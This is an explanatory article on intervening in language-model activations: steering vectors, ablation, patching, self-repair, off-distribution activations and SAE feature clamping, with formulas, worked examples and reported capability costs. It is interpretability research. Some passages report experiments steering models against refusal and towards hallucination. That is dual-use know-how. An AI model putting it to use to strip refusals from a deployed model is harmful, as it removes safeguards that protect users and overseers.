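# Intervening on a language model's activations without losing general capability

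## What it means to intervene on a model's activations

A language model produces text by turning its input into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforming them step by step into a prediction of what comes next. An activation intervention changes some of these numbers while the model runs, without changing the model's weights, the parameters it learned in training. Finetuning, by contrast, changes the weights, and prompting changes the input. Researchers intervene on activations to find out which internal states cause a behaviour. Developers can use the same operations to make a model refuse more or less often, or flatter its user less. But a single activation carries much more than the behaviour of interest, so a change made for one purpose can also make the model worse at arithmetic or less fluent.

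### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a starting vector for each one. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model used in much of this research, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

Each layer has two parts. Attention heads copy information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the vector of the current one, and a feed-forward network (the MLP) then processes each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update from it and adds the update back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. For one token, after layer ℓ, it is simply a sum:

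h⁽ℓ⁾ = h⁽⁰⁾ + (all updates from layers 1 to ℓ)

where h⁽⁰⁾ is the starting vector. After the last layer a final matrix turns the vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

Interventions work because the residual stream is the only channel through which components of a standard transformer communicate across layers and positions, which *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a proposition. If someone overwrites the vector after layer 13, layer 14 computes from the new vector just as it would have from the old one, and attention heads in later layers carry the effects to later tokens. Later layers have no separate copy of the original vector to compare with the new one.

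Elhage and colleagues point out that information a layer adds to the stream stays there until another layer actively removes it, so an edit at one depth can reach all later ones. They also note that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A concept therefore need not sit in any one of the 4,096 numbers, so researchers look for directions, which are weighted combinations of all of them. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Because so many neurons share the stream, many directions probably overlap, and a push along one then moves others too, which is one plausible source of the side effects.

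### One formula for the main interventions

The main methods are all versions of one operation:

h' = h + Rᵀ(t − Rh)

Here h is the activation before the change and h' is the activation after it. R is a matrix whose r rows are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. Rh lists how far h extends along each row, and t lists the values that replace those numbers. Because RRᵀ is the identity matrix, multiplying both sides by R gives Rh' = t. So the activation's values along the rows of R become exactly t, and the part of the activation at right angles to those rows doesn't change.

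As a three-dimensional example, let h = (3, 4, 1) and let R have the single row (0.6, 0.8, 0), so Rh = 5. Setting t = 0 gives h' = (0, 0, 1), and setting t = 2 gives h' = (1.2, 1.6, 1). Each edit changes two of the three coordinates, even though it acts along only one direction.

The formula comes from *ReFT* (2024), which proposes trained edits to activations as an efficient replacement for finetuning. *ReFT* starts from patching and changes where t comes from to get the trained version. The other methods also differ from each other in where t comes from.

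| Intervention | Value put in (t) | Activation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | h − RᵀRh |
| Mean ablation | Rμ, with μ the average activation over many inputs | h + Rᵀ(Rμ − Rh) |
| Clamping | a chosen constant c | h + Rᵀ(c − Rh) |
| Activation patching | Rs, with s the activation on a different input | h + Rᵀ(Rs − Rh) |
| Steering vector | Rh + c, the current value plus a constant | h + Rᵀc |
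| Learned intervention | Wh + b, with W and b trained | h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh) |

If R covers the whole space (r = d, the full dimension), patching reduces to h' = s, which swaps one activation for another. For a steering vector v and a multiplier α, R is the single row v/‖v‖ and the constant is α‖v‖, which gives the familiar form h' = h + αv. The last row of the table is LoReFT, the main method of *ReFT*, which trains W, b and R on examples of the wanted output. Its r is usually tiny. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) treats r = 4 as a competitive baseline, in models whose activations have thousands of dimensions. DiReFT, a variant that needs less compute, doesn't subtract Rh or require orthonormal rows. It still fits the pattern, with t equal to the current value plus a trained function of h.

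Adding a constant and setting a constant cause different problems. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that a steering vector adds the same amount however strongly the model already shows the behaviour, so the multiplier alone does not determine the final value. Suppose two inputs have values of 1 and 5 along a direction for refusal. Adding 5 brings them to 6 and 10, and 10 may be outside the range the model produces without intervention, which would make the activation off-distribution. Clamping at 6 brings both to 6, but this removes the difference between them, which later layers may use. A trained function of h can in principle avoid both problems, given suitable training data.

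The formula does not specify how to find R. R can come from comparing activations on contrasting examples, from searching for the subspace where patching best produces the expected change of answer, or from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands. These directions, called features, are often interpretable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces SAEs to decades of earlier work on sparse coding. SAE features are common targets for clamping, although an SAE measures a feature's current strength with its own encoder instead of with Rh.

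A full description of an intervention also includes where it is applied. *ReFT* defines an intervention as a function, a layer and a set of token positions. The same function can have quite different effects at another layer or on other tokens. Some methods add a gate, a rule that turns the change on or off, or scales it, depending on the input.

### Making a steering vector by contrast

*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method for making a steering vector, contrastive activation addition (CAA). The method starts with a set of questions, each with two possible answers, A and B, one showing the behaviour and the other its opposite. In a question for corrigibility (readiness to accept correction from one's operators), the model is told of a plan to make it use more slang and asked whether it consents.

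The model processes each question twice, once with the letter of the matching answer appended and once with the letter of the opposing answer. Both times the researcher records the residual stream at layer L, at the position of the letter. The vector is the average difference over N questions:

v = (1/N) Σᵢ [a_L(question i, matching letter) − a_L(question i, opposing letter)]

The two versions of a question share all their wording up to the final letter, so subtracting their activations cancels most of what the model has computed about topic or style. Averaging this difference over hundreds of pairs gives a less noisy result than an earlier method, which used a single pair of prompts. The letter does not cancel within a pair, so if the matching answer were A much more often than B, part of the average would be a direction for the letter "A". Panickssery and colleagues found that activations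 always separate by letter, but separate by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers. Anyone building a vector this way should balance the letters and check that activations separate by behaviour at the chosen layer.

At run time, the researcher adds αv to the residual stream at every token after the prompt. A negative α pushes in the opposite direction. In Llama 2 13B Chat, with 50 held-out questions per behaviour, the mean probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with α = 1 and 0.45 with α = −1. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, the mean probability was 0.63 without steering and 0.56 with α = −1, but α = 1 also lowered it slightly, to 0.60, when it should have raised it. Researchers therefore need to test a vector made by the standard recipe in both directions.

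The strength of an intervention depends on more than α. Vectors for different behaviours differ in length, and residual stream activations grow longer from layer to layer, so α = 1 can be a small change in one place and a large one in another. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore reports the length of the added vector divided by the average length of the unsteered activation at that layer. This ratio is the most useful measure of intervention strength because it can be compared across layers and models.

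### Explaining a model and controlling it

Barez and colleagues name understanding and control as aims of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the mechanisms inside neural networks. The operations in the table above serve either aim, but the two aims have different standards of success.

Suppose a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher replaces one activation in that run with the corresponding activation from the model's run on "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the answer becomes "Paris". This is strong evidence that the activation carried the identity of the landmark. The patched model might be unable to add two numbers, but that doesn't matter here because the researcher uses only this one prediction. Damage does matter when it could affect the answer being studied. If a researcher sets an activation to zero and the model names the wrong city, the activation may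 have held the relevant fact, or the later layers may have failed because they received a vector unlike any in training. The wrong answer alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so the choice of replacement value matters a great deal in ablation.

Someone who intervenes to control a model uses the text it produces, so any damage to that text matters. The intervention runs on every request, including the many that have nothing to do with the target behaviour. It also runs at every generated token, and each token becomes input for the next, so small errors can compound. Panickssery and colleagues saw free text degrade at larger multipliers, so they restricted their range. They suspect that adding the vector at every position limits how large the multiplier can be. In Raj's free-text tests, 12 of 288 matched sets of responses contained one that had not ended after 4,096 tokens. These failures,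 which an experiment that read only the first predicted token would have missed, all came from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct when it was steered against refusal or towards hallucination.

An edit that helps explain a model's behavior is not necessarily suitable for use in a deployed model. For example, removing a direction from the residual stream may prove that refusal depends on it and still be a poor way to change refusal in deployment.

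### Measuring the effect and the cost

A behaviour score measures how strongly a model shows the target behaviour. Raj takes questions with one matching and one opposing answer, reads off their logits z⁺ and z⁻, and turns them into a probability over just those two:

π = exp(z⁺) / (exp(z⁺) + exp(z⁻))

The score is the mean of π over the test questions, and the effect of an intervention is the score with it minus the score without it. Scoring free text requires a judge. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate answers from 1 to 10, while *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) sampled ten continuations per prompt and used the share that a classifier labelled toxic. Scores based on π and scores of free text can show different effects for the same intervention. In Raj's free-text tests, steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both raised the hallucination rating, from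 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale of 0 to 4.

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), the usual test of general knowledge, is a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Some researchers report accuracy, and others report the mean probability of the correct option, which can reveal smaller losses. Panickssery and colleagues reduced each question to two options, so a model with no knowledge would average 0.50. Llama 2 13B Chat averaged 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with the various steering vectors. The researchers describe the effect as not significant, but the drop to 0.57, which came from steering against hallucination, removes nearly half of the model's margin over guessing.

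GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics word problems that take several steps to solve. The model has to write out its own solution, and one bad step can spoil the answer, so the test can reveal damage that multiple-choice questions miss. Raj used settings chosen to keep losses on MMLU and two other multiple-choice benchmarks within three percentage points, yet GSM8K accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 points across 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction. That average is hard to dismiss, although the individual figures are unreliable because he used 64 questions and only 14 of the 56 falls were statistically clear.

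Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. For a text of N tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens))

and a value of 16 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. Lower is better. Models divide text into tokens differently, so only the change within one model means anything. In Raj's 56 cases perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose by 6.63% on average.

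Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the model's next-token probabilities before the intervention, p₀, with those after it, p₁:

KL(p₀ ‖ p₁) = Σₓ p₀(x) log(p₀(x) / p₁(x))

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and is zero only if no probability changed. The measure doesn't require correct answers, so one can compute it on any prompt, but it doesn't distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. A large divergence may be desirable on prompts about the target behaviour, so the informative figure is the divergence on unrelated prompts.

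None of the capability measures means much without the behaviour score, or the other way round. An intervention of zero strength has no capability loss, and one that reduces the model to gibberish may well stop it from flattering anyone. Fereidouni and colleagues hold that steering methods are best compared by the trade-off between behaviour change and capability loss, and Raj wants every claim about steering to name the capabilities that the researcher protected. The result of an intervention is thus a pair of numbers:

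(change in behaviour score, change in capability score)

with the benchmark named and both changes taken at the same strength. In the tests by Fereidouni and colleagues on Gemma-3 4B, the unsteered model gave toxic continuations 6.52% of the time and scored 0.586 on MMLU. With CAST, which adds a steering vector only where a gate finds the context relevant, the figures were 3.70% and 0.570. That is 2.82 points less toxicity for 0.016 of MMLU. Perplexity in the same test went slightly down, from 16.06 to 15.88, so a report that gave perplexity as its only capability measure would have shown no cost at all.

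## Ablation and patching of activations

To change a behaviour precisely, a researcher first needs to know which activations cause it. The standard ways to find out are patching, which replaces an activation with one from another run, and ablation, which replaces it with a value that carries no information about the current input.

### Patching one activation at a time

Researchers often test these methods on a sentence with two names, where the model must predict the name that occurs only once. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend pairing such a sentence with one that differs in a single respect. Here one word is enough:

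- Clean prompt: "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" (answer: "Mary")
- Corrupted prompt: the same, except that "Mary" gave the milk (answer: "John")

The score is the logit difference:

LD = logit("Mary") − logit("John")

Suppose, for illustration, that LD is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. A difference of 3 makes "Mary" about 20 times as probable as "John", since e³ ≈ 20. Raising both logits equally doesn't change LD, so it measures only the choice between the names.

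*PatchLens* (2026) describes the experiment as three passes through the model:

1. Run the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record LD.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, overwrite the activation at one layer and token position with the saved one, and record the new LD.

*Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) defines the patching effect as the change in logit difference. Dividing this by the gap between the two unpatched runs makes it comparable across prompts:

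fraction restored = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

If a patch raises LD from −3 to 0, the effect is 3 and the fraction restored is 3/6 = 0.5.

The researcher repeats the third pass for every layer and position. If each word and the full stop is one token, the prompt has 15 tokens, so a model with 32 layers needs 480 patched runs. Some of the results follow from the architecture, so the researcher can use them to check the code. The first eight tokens are the same in both prompts, and attention only copies information from earlier tokens, so patching any of these eight must change nothing. Replacing the starting vector of the ninth token, the name that differs, must give LD = 3, because it turns the corrupted run into the clean one. Replacing the last token's vector after the last layer must also give 3, because the logits come from that vector alone. The other results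 show where, between these two points, the information moves from the name to the end of the sentence.

Heimersheim and Nanda advise patching the residual stream first, then the outputs of individual attention heads and MLPs. Researchers can then use path patching, which lets the replacement reach only one chosen later component, to find out whether two components interact directly or through a third. For large models, attribution patching, a faster approximation, can reduce the number of runs.

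The result of patching depends on how the two prompts differ. In the pair above, the answer changes from "Mary" to "John" and also from the second name to the first. If the corrupted prompt were "Mary and John went to the store. Mary gave…", the answer would change to "John" but still be the second name, so patching would find activations that carry the name's identity and miss those that carry its position. Patching with either pair would miss a component that only detects that the sentence calls for a name, because its output is the same in both runs. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend narrow variations when exploring and a wide range of prompts when confirming a hypothesis, though even then the conclusion covers only the kinds of prompts tested.

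### Sufficiency and necessity

Suppose the sweep leads to one attention head. Copying its clean output into the corrupted run raises LD from −3 to 0, which restores half of the gap. Copying its corrupted output into the clean run lowers LD only from 3 to 2, a sixth of the gap. These results are compatible because patching clean activations into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while patching corrupted activations into the clean run (noising) tests whether the original activations are necessary to maintain it.

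Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with a later component that depends on two earlier ones, A and B:

| The later component needs | Clean A put into the corrupted run | Corrupted A put into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| both A and B | no effect, because B is still wrong | breaks the behaviour |
| either A or B | restores the behaviour | no effect, because B is still right |

So denoising alone would miss A in the first case, and noising alone would miss it in the second. Both cases can occur in real transformers, because a head may depend on an earlier head, and a model may have a spare head that can perform the same function as another.

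Denoising can also mislead researchers about where a behaviour starts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's hypothetical circuit, the model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring only the neuron's output recovers the answer, because its clean value already reflects the clean head and the clean words. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both words.

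For a researcher who wants to suppress a behaviour by removing an activation, evidence that the activation is necessary for the behaviour is more relevant, but producing the behaviour where it is absent calls for evidence that the activation is sufficient.

### Choosing the replacement value

Many behaviours can't be switched off by changing one word of the prompt. For example, it is hard to write a corrupted version of every prompt that might elicit flattery. Ablation doesn't need a matched prompt, but the researcher has to choose a value to replace the original activation.

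In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways that replacing a component's activation can harm the model's output. Deletion removes information that later layers would have used, such as which name occurs twice. Spoofing inserts false information. If the new value comes from a sentence about Alice and Bob, it may push the model towards "Alice", or it may conflict with the rest of the residual stream and produce later activations unlike any in training. Only the harm from deletion measures how much the model depends on the component.

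Zero ablation removes everything a component adds to the residual stream, including any constant amount that later layers rely on. The loss may therefore be large even if the component carries no information about the input. Heimersheim and Nanda note that zero has no special meaning for an activation.

Mean ablation keeps the part of an activation that is constant across inputs and removes the variation between them. The test therefore depends on which inputs are averaged. An average over sentences with two names probably still carries the information that a name should come next, whereas an average over general text probably doesn't.

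Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on another, randomly chosen input. The replacement is a value the model actually produced, but it carries information about the wrong input. Results can vary between draws, so the researcher has to average over several.

Li and Janson propose a fourth choice, optimal ablation, which uses the constant that does the least harm:

a* = argminₐ E[ L(model's output with the component set to a, model's original output) ]

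Here E is the average over the task's prompts and L is a loss such as KL divergence. This tests how well the rest of the model can perform when the component supplies no information about the input. No other uninformative replacement can have a lower expected loss. The expected loss of a random replacement that is independent of the input is an average of the losses of many constants, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. Any loss above the optimal one must therefore come from the choice of replacement value.

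Li and Janson measured this difference on the two-name task in GPT-2 Small, an old open model. They ablated each attention head and MLP separately and compared the losses. The table gives the result for the median component.

| Replacement value | Optimal loss as a share of the measured loss | Share due to the replacement value |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 88.9% |
| Mean | 33.0% | 67.0% |
| Resampled | 17.7% | 82.3% |

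With each of the three usual methods, at least two thirds of the measured loss came from the inserted value. The shares in the last column are lower bounds because even the best constant may insert some false information. Patching from a matched prompt with different names did much better, as the optimal loss was 88.9% of the loss it caused. That comparison is less clean because the patched activation still depends on the original sentence and may carry useful information about it. The choice of method also affects which components look important. The rank correlation with matched-prompt patching was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

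The best constant cannot be calculated from a formula, so researchers find it by gradient descent. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, the model's weights stay fixed while the constant is trained, starting from the mean, for up to 1,000 steps in batches of 20 prompts. Training stops early if the loss on separate validation prompts has not improved for 150 steps. An unbalanced set of training prompts could make the component look less important than it is. For example, if "Mary" were the right answer to most of the prompts, a constant that favoured "Mary" would lower the loss. The training prompts should therefore balance the possible answers.

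The replacement value matters even more when a researcher ablates many components together. To test a circuit, a set of components and connections thought to produce a behaviour, researchers can ablate everything outside it and check whether the behaviour survives. Li and Janson searched for circuits of 1,000 connections for the two-name task. The loss with optimal ablation was 32% lower than with matched-prompt patching, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resampling. They also re-examined a circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand. Under the older methods, the hand-made circuit looked poor because an algorithm could find circuits with fewer connections and a loss 84–85% lower, but under optimal ablation the best circuit of the same size improved on it by only 29%.

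The replacement value also changed where facts appeared to be in GPT-2 XL. Li and Janson removed the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and then restored the activations of five neighbouring attention layers at the last token. When they used random noise to remove the subject, the best group of layers recovered 20.2% of the lost probability, and groups centred on layers 15–23 recovered 7.0% on average. With an optimal constant, the figures were 42.6% and 1.7%, which separated the layers that mattered from the others much more clearly.

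### How later layers hide a component's role

A poor replacement activation makes a component look too important. Self-repair makes it look less important than it is, because later parts of the model compensate for the ablation and the output changes less than the component's normal contribution would suggest.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of ablating layers in Chinchilla 7B, a Google DeepMind language model, using 1,209 prompts about facts. It first measured each layer's direct effect, the amount its output adds directly to the logit of the model's preferred answer. It then replaced the layer's output with values from 15 other prompts and recorded how far the logit fell. For most prompts and layers, the fall was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation can also disrupt later layers.

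When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer in Chinchilla 7B, other layers partly compensated. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than before. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. The late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less once the attention layer that promoted the answer was gone. At the middle layers, the two mechanisms together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training, can't explain the compensation, because Chinchilla 7B was trained without it.

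Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair for single attention heads and on general text. They measure it as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In the two-name example, ablation with the corrupted output reduced LD by 1. If the head's direct contribution to LD had fallen by 2.5, later components would have restored 1.5, and the measured drop would have been only 40% of the drop in the head's direct contribution.

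Some of this repair comes from normalization rather than from a response by another head or MLP. Before the final matrix, LayerNorm (or its simpler version, RMSNorm) divides the residual stream vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, so the divisor shrinks and what remains is amplified, including other contributions to the right answer. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this could account for about 30% of the self-repair of direct effects. The effect also depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect, the divisor shrank in 90.66% of cases with resampling, 98.75% with the mean and 100% with zero.

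More recent models may have a further source of compensation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of what the layer before it added. When they removed a layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer's output could switch from opposing that contribution to pointing in the same direction, most strongly in the earlier layers. They caution that this removal puts the model in a state that doesn't occur in normal use, and that the compensation might have another cause. The pattern was absent in Phi and GPT-2, but GPT-2 Small has backup heads for the two-name task, so reversal between neighbouring layers cannot explain all self-repair.

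A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a component doesn't matter. A researcher can compare it with the direct effect and, if the direct effect is much larger, look for later components whose contributions changed. Ablating those components as well tests whether they were compensating. Denoising also helps, since it can find a component that has a backup. Heimersheim and Nanda note that repair is usually incomplete, so if ablating a component removes X from a logit and its backup restores 0.7X, the remaining drop of 0.3X may still be visible. Rushing and Nanda found that repair varied widely from token to token and that ablating a head sometimes improved the prediction, so averages are less reliable for individual predictions.

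### Patched activations outside the model's normal range

Using values from real runs doesn't guarantee a realistic activation. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a simple geometric proof. Suppose that the natural activations for some class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1, centred at (0, 0). The activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge. If a researcher takes the first coordinate from the former and the second from the latter, the patched activation is (1, 1). Its distance from the centre is

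√(1² + 1²) = √2 ≈ 1.41

so it lies outside the disc, although both original activations were natural.

Some pairs of activations can be combined without leaving the unit disk. Taking the first coordinate of (0.6, 0.8) and the second of (0.8, 0.6) gives (0.6, 0.6), which is 0.85 from the origin. The result lies outside the disk only when the squares of the two chosen coordinates sum to more than 1. Grant and colleagues also prove that if the activations fill a convex shape, some patch will produce an off-distribution activation unless the shape is a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes. Replacing the whole vector avoids mixing coordinates at that position, but the new vector can still be an unusual match for the vectors at other positions.

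#### Measurements on three methods

The proof doesn't establish how common the problem is in practice, so Grant and colleagues tested three methods on language models:

- They added the average difference between two conditions to activations in Llama 3 8B Instruct, using 100 contexts and four token positions.
- They passed 2,000 activations from layer 25 of the same model through an SAE and used the reconstructions, without changing any feature.
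- They patched a subspace found by Boundless DAS, a method that searches for the directions carrying a chosen variable, in a 7B Llama-based model, and compared 1,000 patched activations with natural ones.

Grant and colleagues measured the gap between natural and altered activations with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. With the SAE, reconstruction alone was enough to produce a shift. They stress that the shifts don't make the methods invalid, since some departures from the natural range have no effect on the conclusion.

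#### Harmless and pernicious divergence

A departure from normal activations doesn't undermine a claim about the model's output if it has no effect on later computation. For example, if a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, adding any v with Wv = 0 doesn't change the result, because W(h + v) = Wh. The same can happen in nonlinear parts of the model. If later layers use only the sign of a number, replacing 5 with 2 makes no difference, even if 2 never normally occurs with the other values. But the same change could matter to a claim about what happens inside those layers, so whether a departure is harmless depends on what the researcher wants to conclude.

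Pernicious cases arise when the altered activation switches on a part of the network that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues construct a small example with an activation of four numbers and three units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
u₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
u₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network assigns an input to class A if its score, u₁ + u₂ + u₃, is positive. The natural activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), with scores of 0.25 and 0.5. Those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and both score 0. Unit u₃ is zero for all four activations.

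The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first class-B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which scores 0.5, so the network now assigns it to class A. However, u₁ and u₂ are still zero, and the whole score comes from u₃, which plays no part in how the network normally recognises class A. The changed classification therefore does not show that the intervention found the usual cause. Moving the activation to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the nearest point between the two natural class-A activations, returns the score to 0. That point is also the mean of the two class-A activations, so the example shows a risk of mean ablation too, since the average of two activations that produce a behaviour may not produce it.

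Such an effect can also stay hidden until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a class C, whose score is u₃ + c − 1, where c comes from the context. The altered activation scores 0.25 for class A. At c = 0.5 it scores 0 for class C, so the intervention seems to work as intended. At c = 0.9 it scores 0.4 for class C and the prediction changes to C, which would not happen with any of the natural activations. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far altered activations are from natural ones and testing the intervention in varied contexts.

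#### Reducing the divergence

They also propose a way to keep patched activations closer to the natural range when a method trains the subspace to patch. The method needs a target for each patched activation h'. Suppose the patch should produce an activation with "Mary" as the answer and the second position as its place. The target, h_CL, is the average of natural activations that have those same values. Training then adds the counterfactual latent loss

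L_CL = ½‖h' − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(h', h_CL)

to the usual loss for producing the right behaviour, with a weight ε. The first term penalises distance from the target and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. In the Boundless DAS experiment, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the accuracy of the patches.

A modified version applies the loss only to the directions that carry the chosen variables. On artificial data with two meaningful dimensions and 16 of noise, it reduced the distance along the meaningful dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The learned directions also transferred better to classes left out of training. Across 30 training runs, those with larger distances tended to have lower accuracy on the new classes (R² = 0.73), but the runs used three different combinations of losses, so the distance may not be the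 cause. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that inactive parts of the network could still switch on even when the distance is smaller. The method also needs natural examples with known values of each variable, which are easier to get for names in a sentence than for a trait such as sycophancy.

### Short tests and lasting ablations

Patching and ablation work best for short, local tests. The researcher examines one prediction at a time, and can repeat the test in both directions or with several replacement values to check whether the conclusion holds.

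The same experiments give little information about how much capability a model would lose if a developer left an ablation in place. They score the next token, mostly on narrow sets of prompts, and don't measure how well the model writes a long answer with a component missing. The closest evidence comes from Rushing and Nanda, who ablated individual heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of The Pile, the general text collection it was trained on. Even where later components compensated, the correct token's logit fell by a small but noticeable amount on average.

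A drop in the correct token's logit doesn't translate directly into a drop in accuracy on MMLU or GSM8K. If that logit falls by 0.2 and the others stay the same, the token's odds fall by about 18%, since e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82. This may not affect the model's choice when it is confident, but it can when two tokens are close. The variation in self-repair makes the drop in accuracy harder to predict from an average.

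A developer who plans to leave an ablation on therefore has to measure directly how much it harms the model's general capability, and reconsider the value that replaces the component's activation. A constant trained on two-name sentences minimises the loss on those sentences, but it is not trained to preserve the model's performance on arithmetic or code. Training the constant on a broad sample of text is probably a better starting point, although this alone cannot restore information that other tasks need from the ablated component.

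## Clamping interpretable features at a fixed value

Ablating an attention head also removes whatever the head contributes to other behaviours. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a researcher can make a smaller change by clamping a single feature and leaving the others alone.

### The algorithm

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns the activation h into a list of feature strengths z₁, z₂ and so on, nearly all of them zero and none negative. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction dᵢ and adds up the results, along with a constant vector b:

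ĥ = b + Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ

The result ĥ is only an approximation of h, and the difference e = h − ĥ is the reconstruction error. The standard procedure comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the archived version of a study that Anthropic first released in May 2024:

1. Encode h to get the feature strengths.
2. Decode them to get ĥ, and save the error e = h − ĥ.
3. Replace the strength z of the chosen feature with a constant c.
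4. Decode the altered list to get ĥ'.
5. Add the saved error back and pass h' = ĥ' + e to the next layer.

The two reconstructions differ in one term only, so everything else cancels:

h' − h = (ĥ' + e) − (ĥ + e) = cd − zd = (c − z)d

The procedure therefore moves the activation along d by c − z. Without step 5, the next layer would receive ĥ in place of h at every token, even where c = z. Grant and colleagues found that this substitution alone moves activations away from their natural range.

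For example, suppose h = (3, 4, 1) and the encoder finds two active features, one with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and strength 4, and the other with direction (0, 0, 1) and strength 0.5. With b = 0, the reconstruction is (2.4, 3.2, 0.5) and the error is (0.6, 0.8, 0.5). Clamping the first feature at 10 changes the reconstruction to (6, 8, 0.5), and adding the error gives h' = (6.6, 8.8, 1). The change from h to h' is (3.6, 4.8, 0), which is (10 − 4) times the first feature's direction.

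The new activation has a component of 11 along that direction, although the clamp value was 10, because the procedure added back the error, which had a component of 1 along it. Clamping by projection, without an SAE, as in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, would have given exactly 10. The two versions often have the same name, so a description of a clamp should include how it measures the current strength.

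### Clamping to zero and clamping high

The factor c − z makes clamping at zero very different from clamping at a high value. Suppose a feature for the Eiffel Tower has the following strengths on a seven-word sentence (the numbers are invented, and each word is one token).

| Token | Strength z | Change with c = 0 | Change with c = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| We | 0 | 0 | +8 |
| climbed | 0 | 0 | +8 |
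| the | 0 | 0 | +8 |
| Eiffel | 4 | −4 | +4 |
| Tower | 3 | −3 | +5 |
| at | 0 | 0 | +8 |
| noon | 0 | 0 | +8 |

With c = 0, five of the seven activations stay the same. If a text never activates the feature, clamping it at 0 doesn't change the model's output, so no capability is lost on that text. With c = 8, every activation changes. A clamp this high causes the largest changes on words unrelated to the tower, where a developer would least want it to have an effect.

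Real features can be much sparser than this one. *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025) uses a feature in layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a listed activation density of 0.007%. In text similar to that used to measure the density, clamping the feature to zero would change about 7 tokens in 100,000, while clamping it at 8 would change nearly every token. Clamping a feature below zero changes every token, because SAE feature strengths are never negative.

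The exact zero comes from the SAE's encoder, which outputs zero for a feature unless the evidence for it is strong enough. An activation's projection onto a direction is rarely exactly zero, so ablating a direction without an SAE changes almost every activation at least slightly.

Clamping to zero is only as precise as the encoder. If the feature also fires on some kinds of code, for example, the clamp will alter those activations too. Clamping one feature may also fail to remove the behaviour, because a model can represent the same subject with several features. Louapre found 19 candidate features for the Eiffel Tower, spread over all seven layers for which he had SAEs. Clamping to zero doesn't help if the aim is to add a missing behaviour, so the developer then has to use a high clamp and accept its effect on every token.

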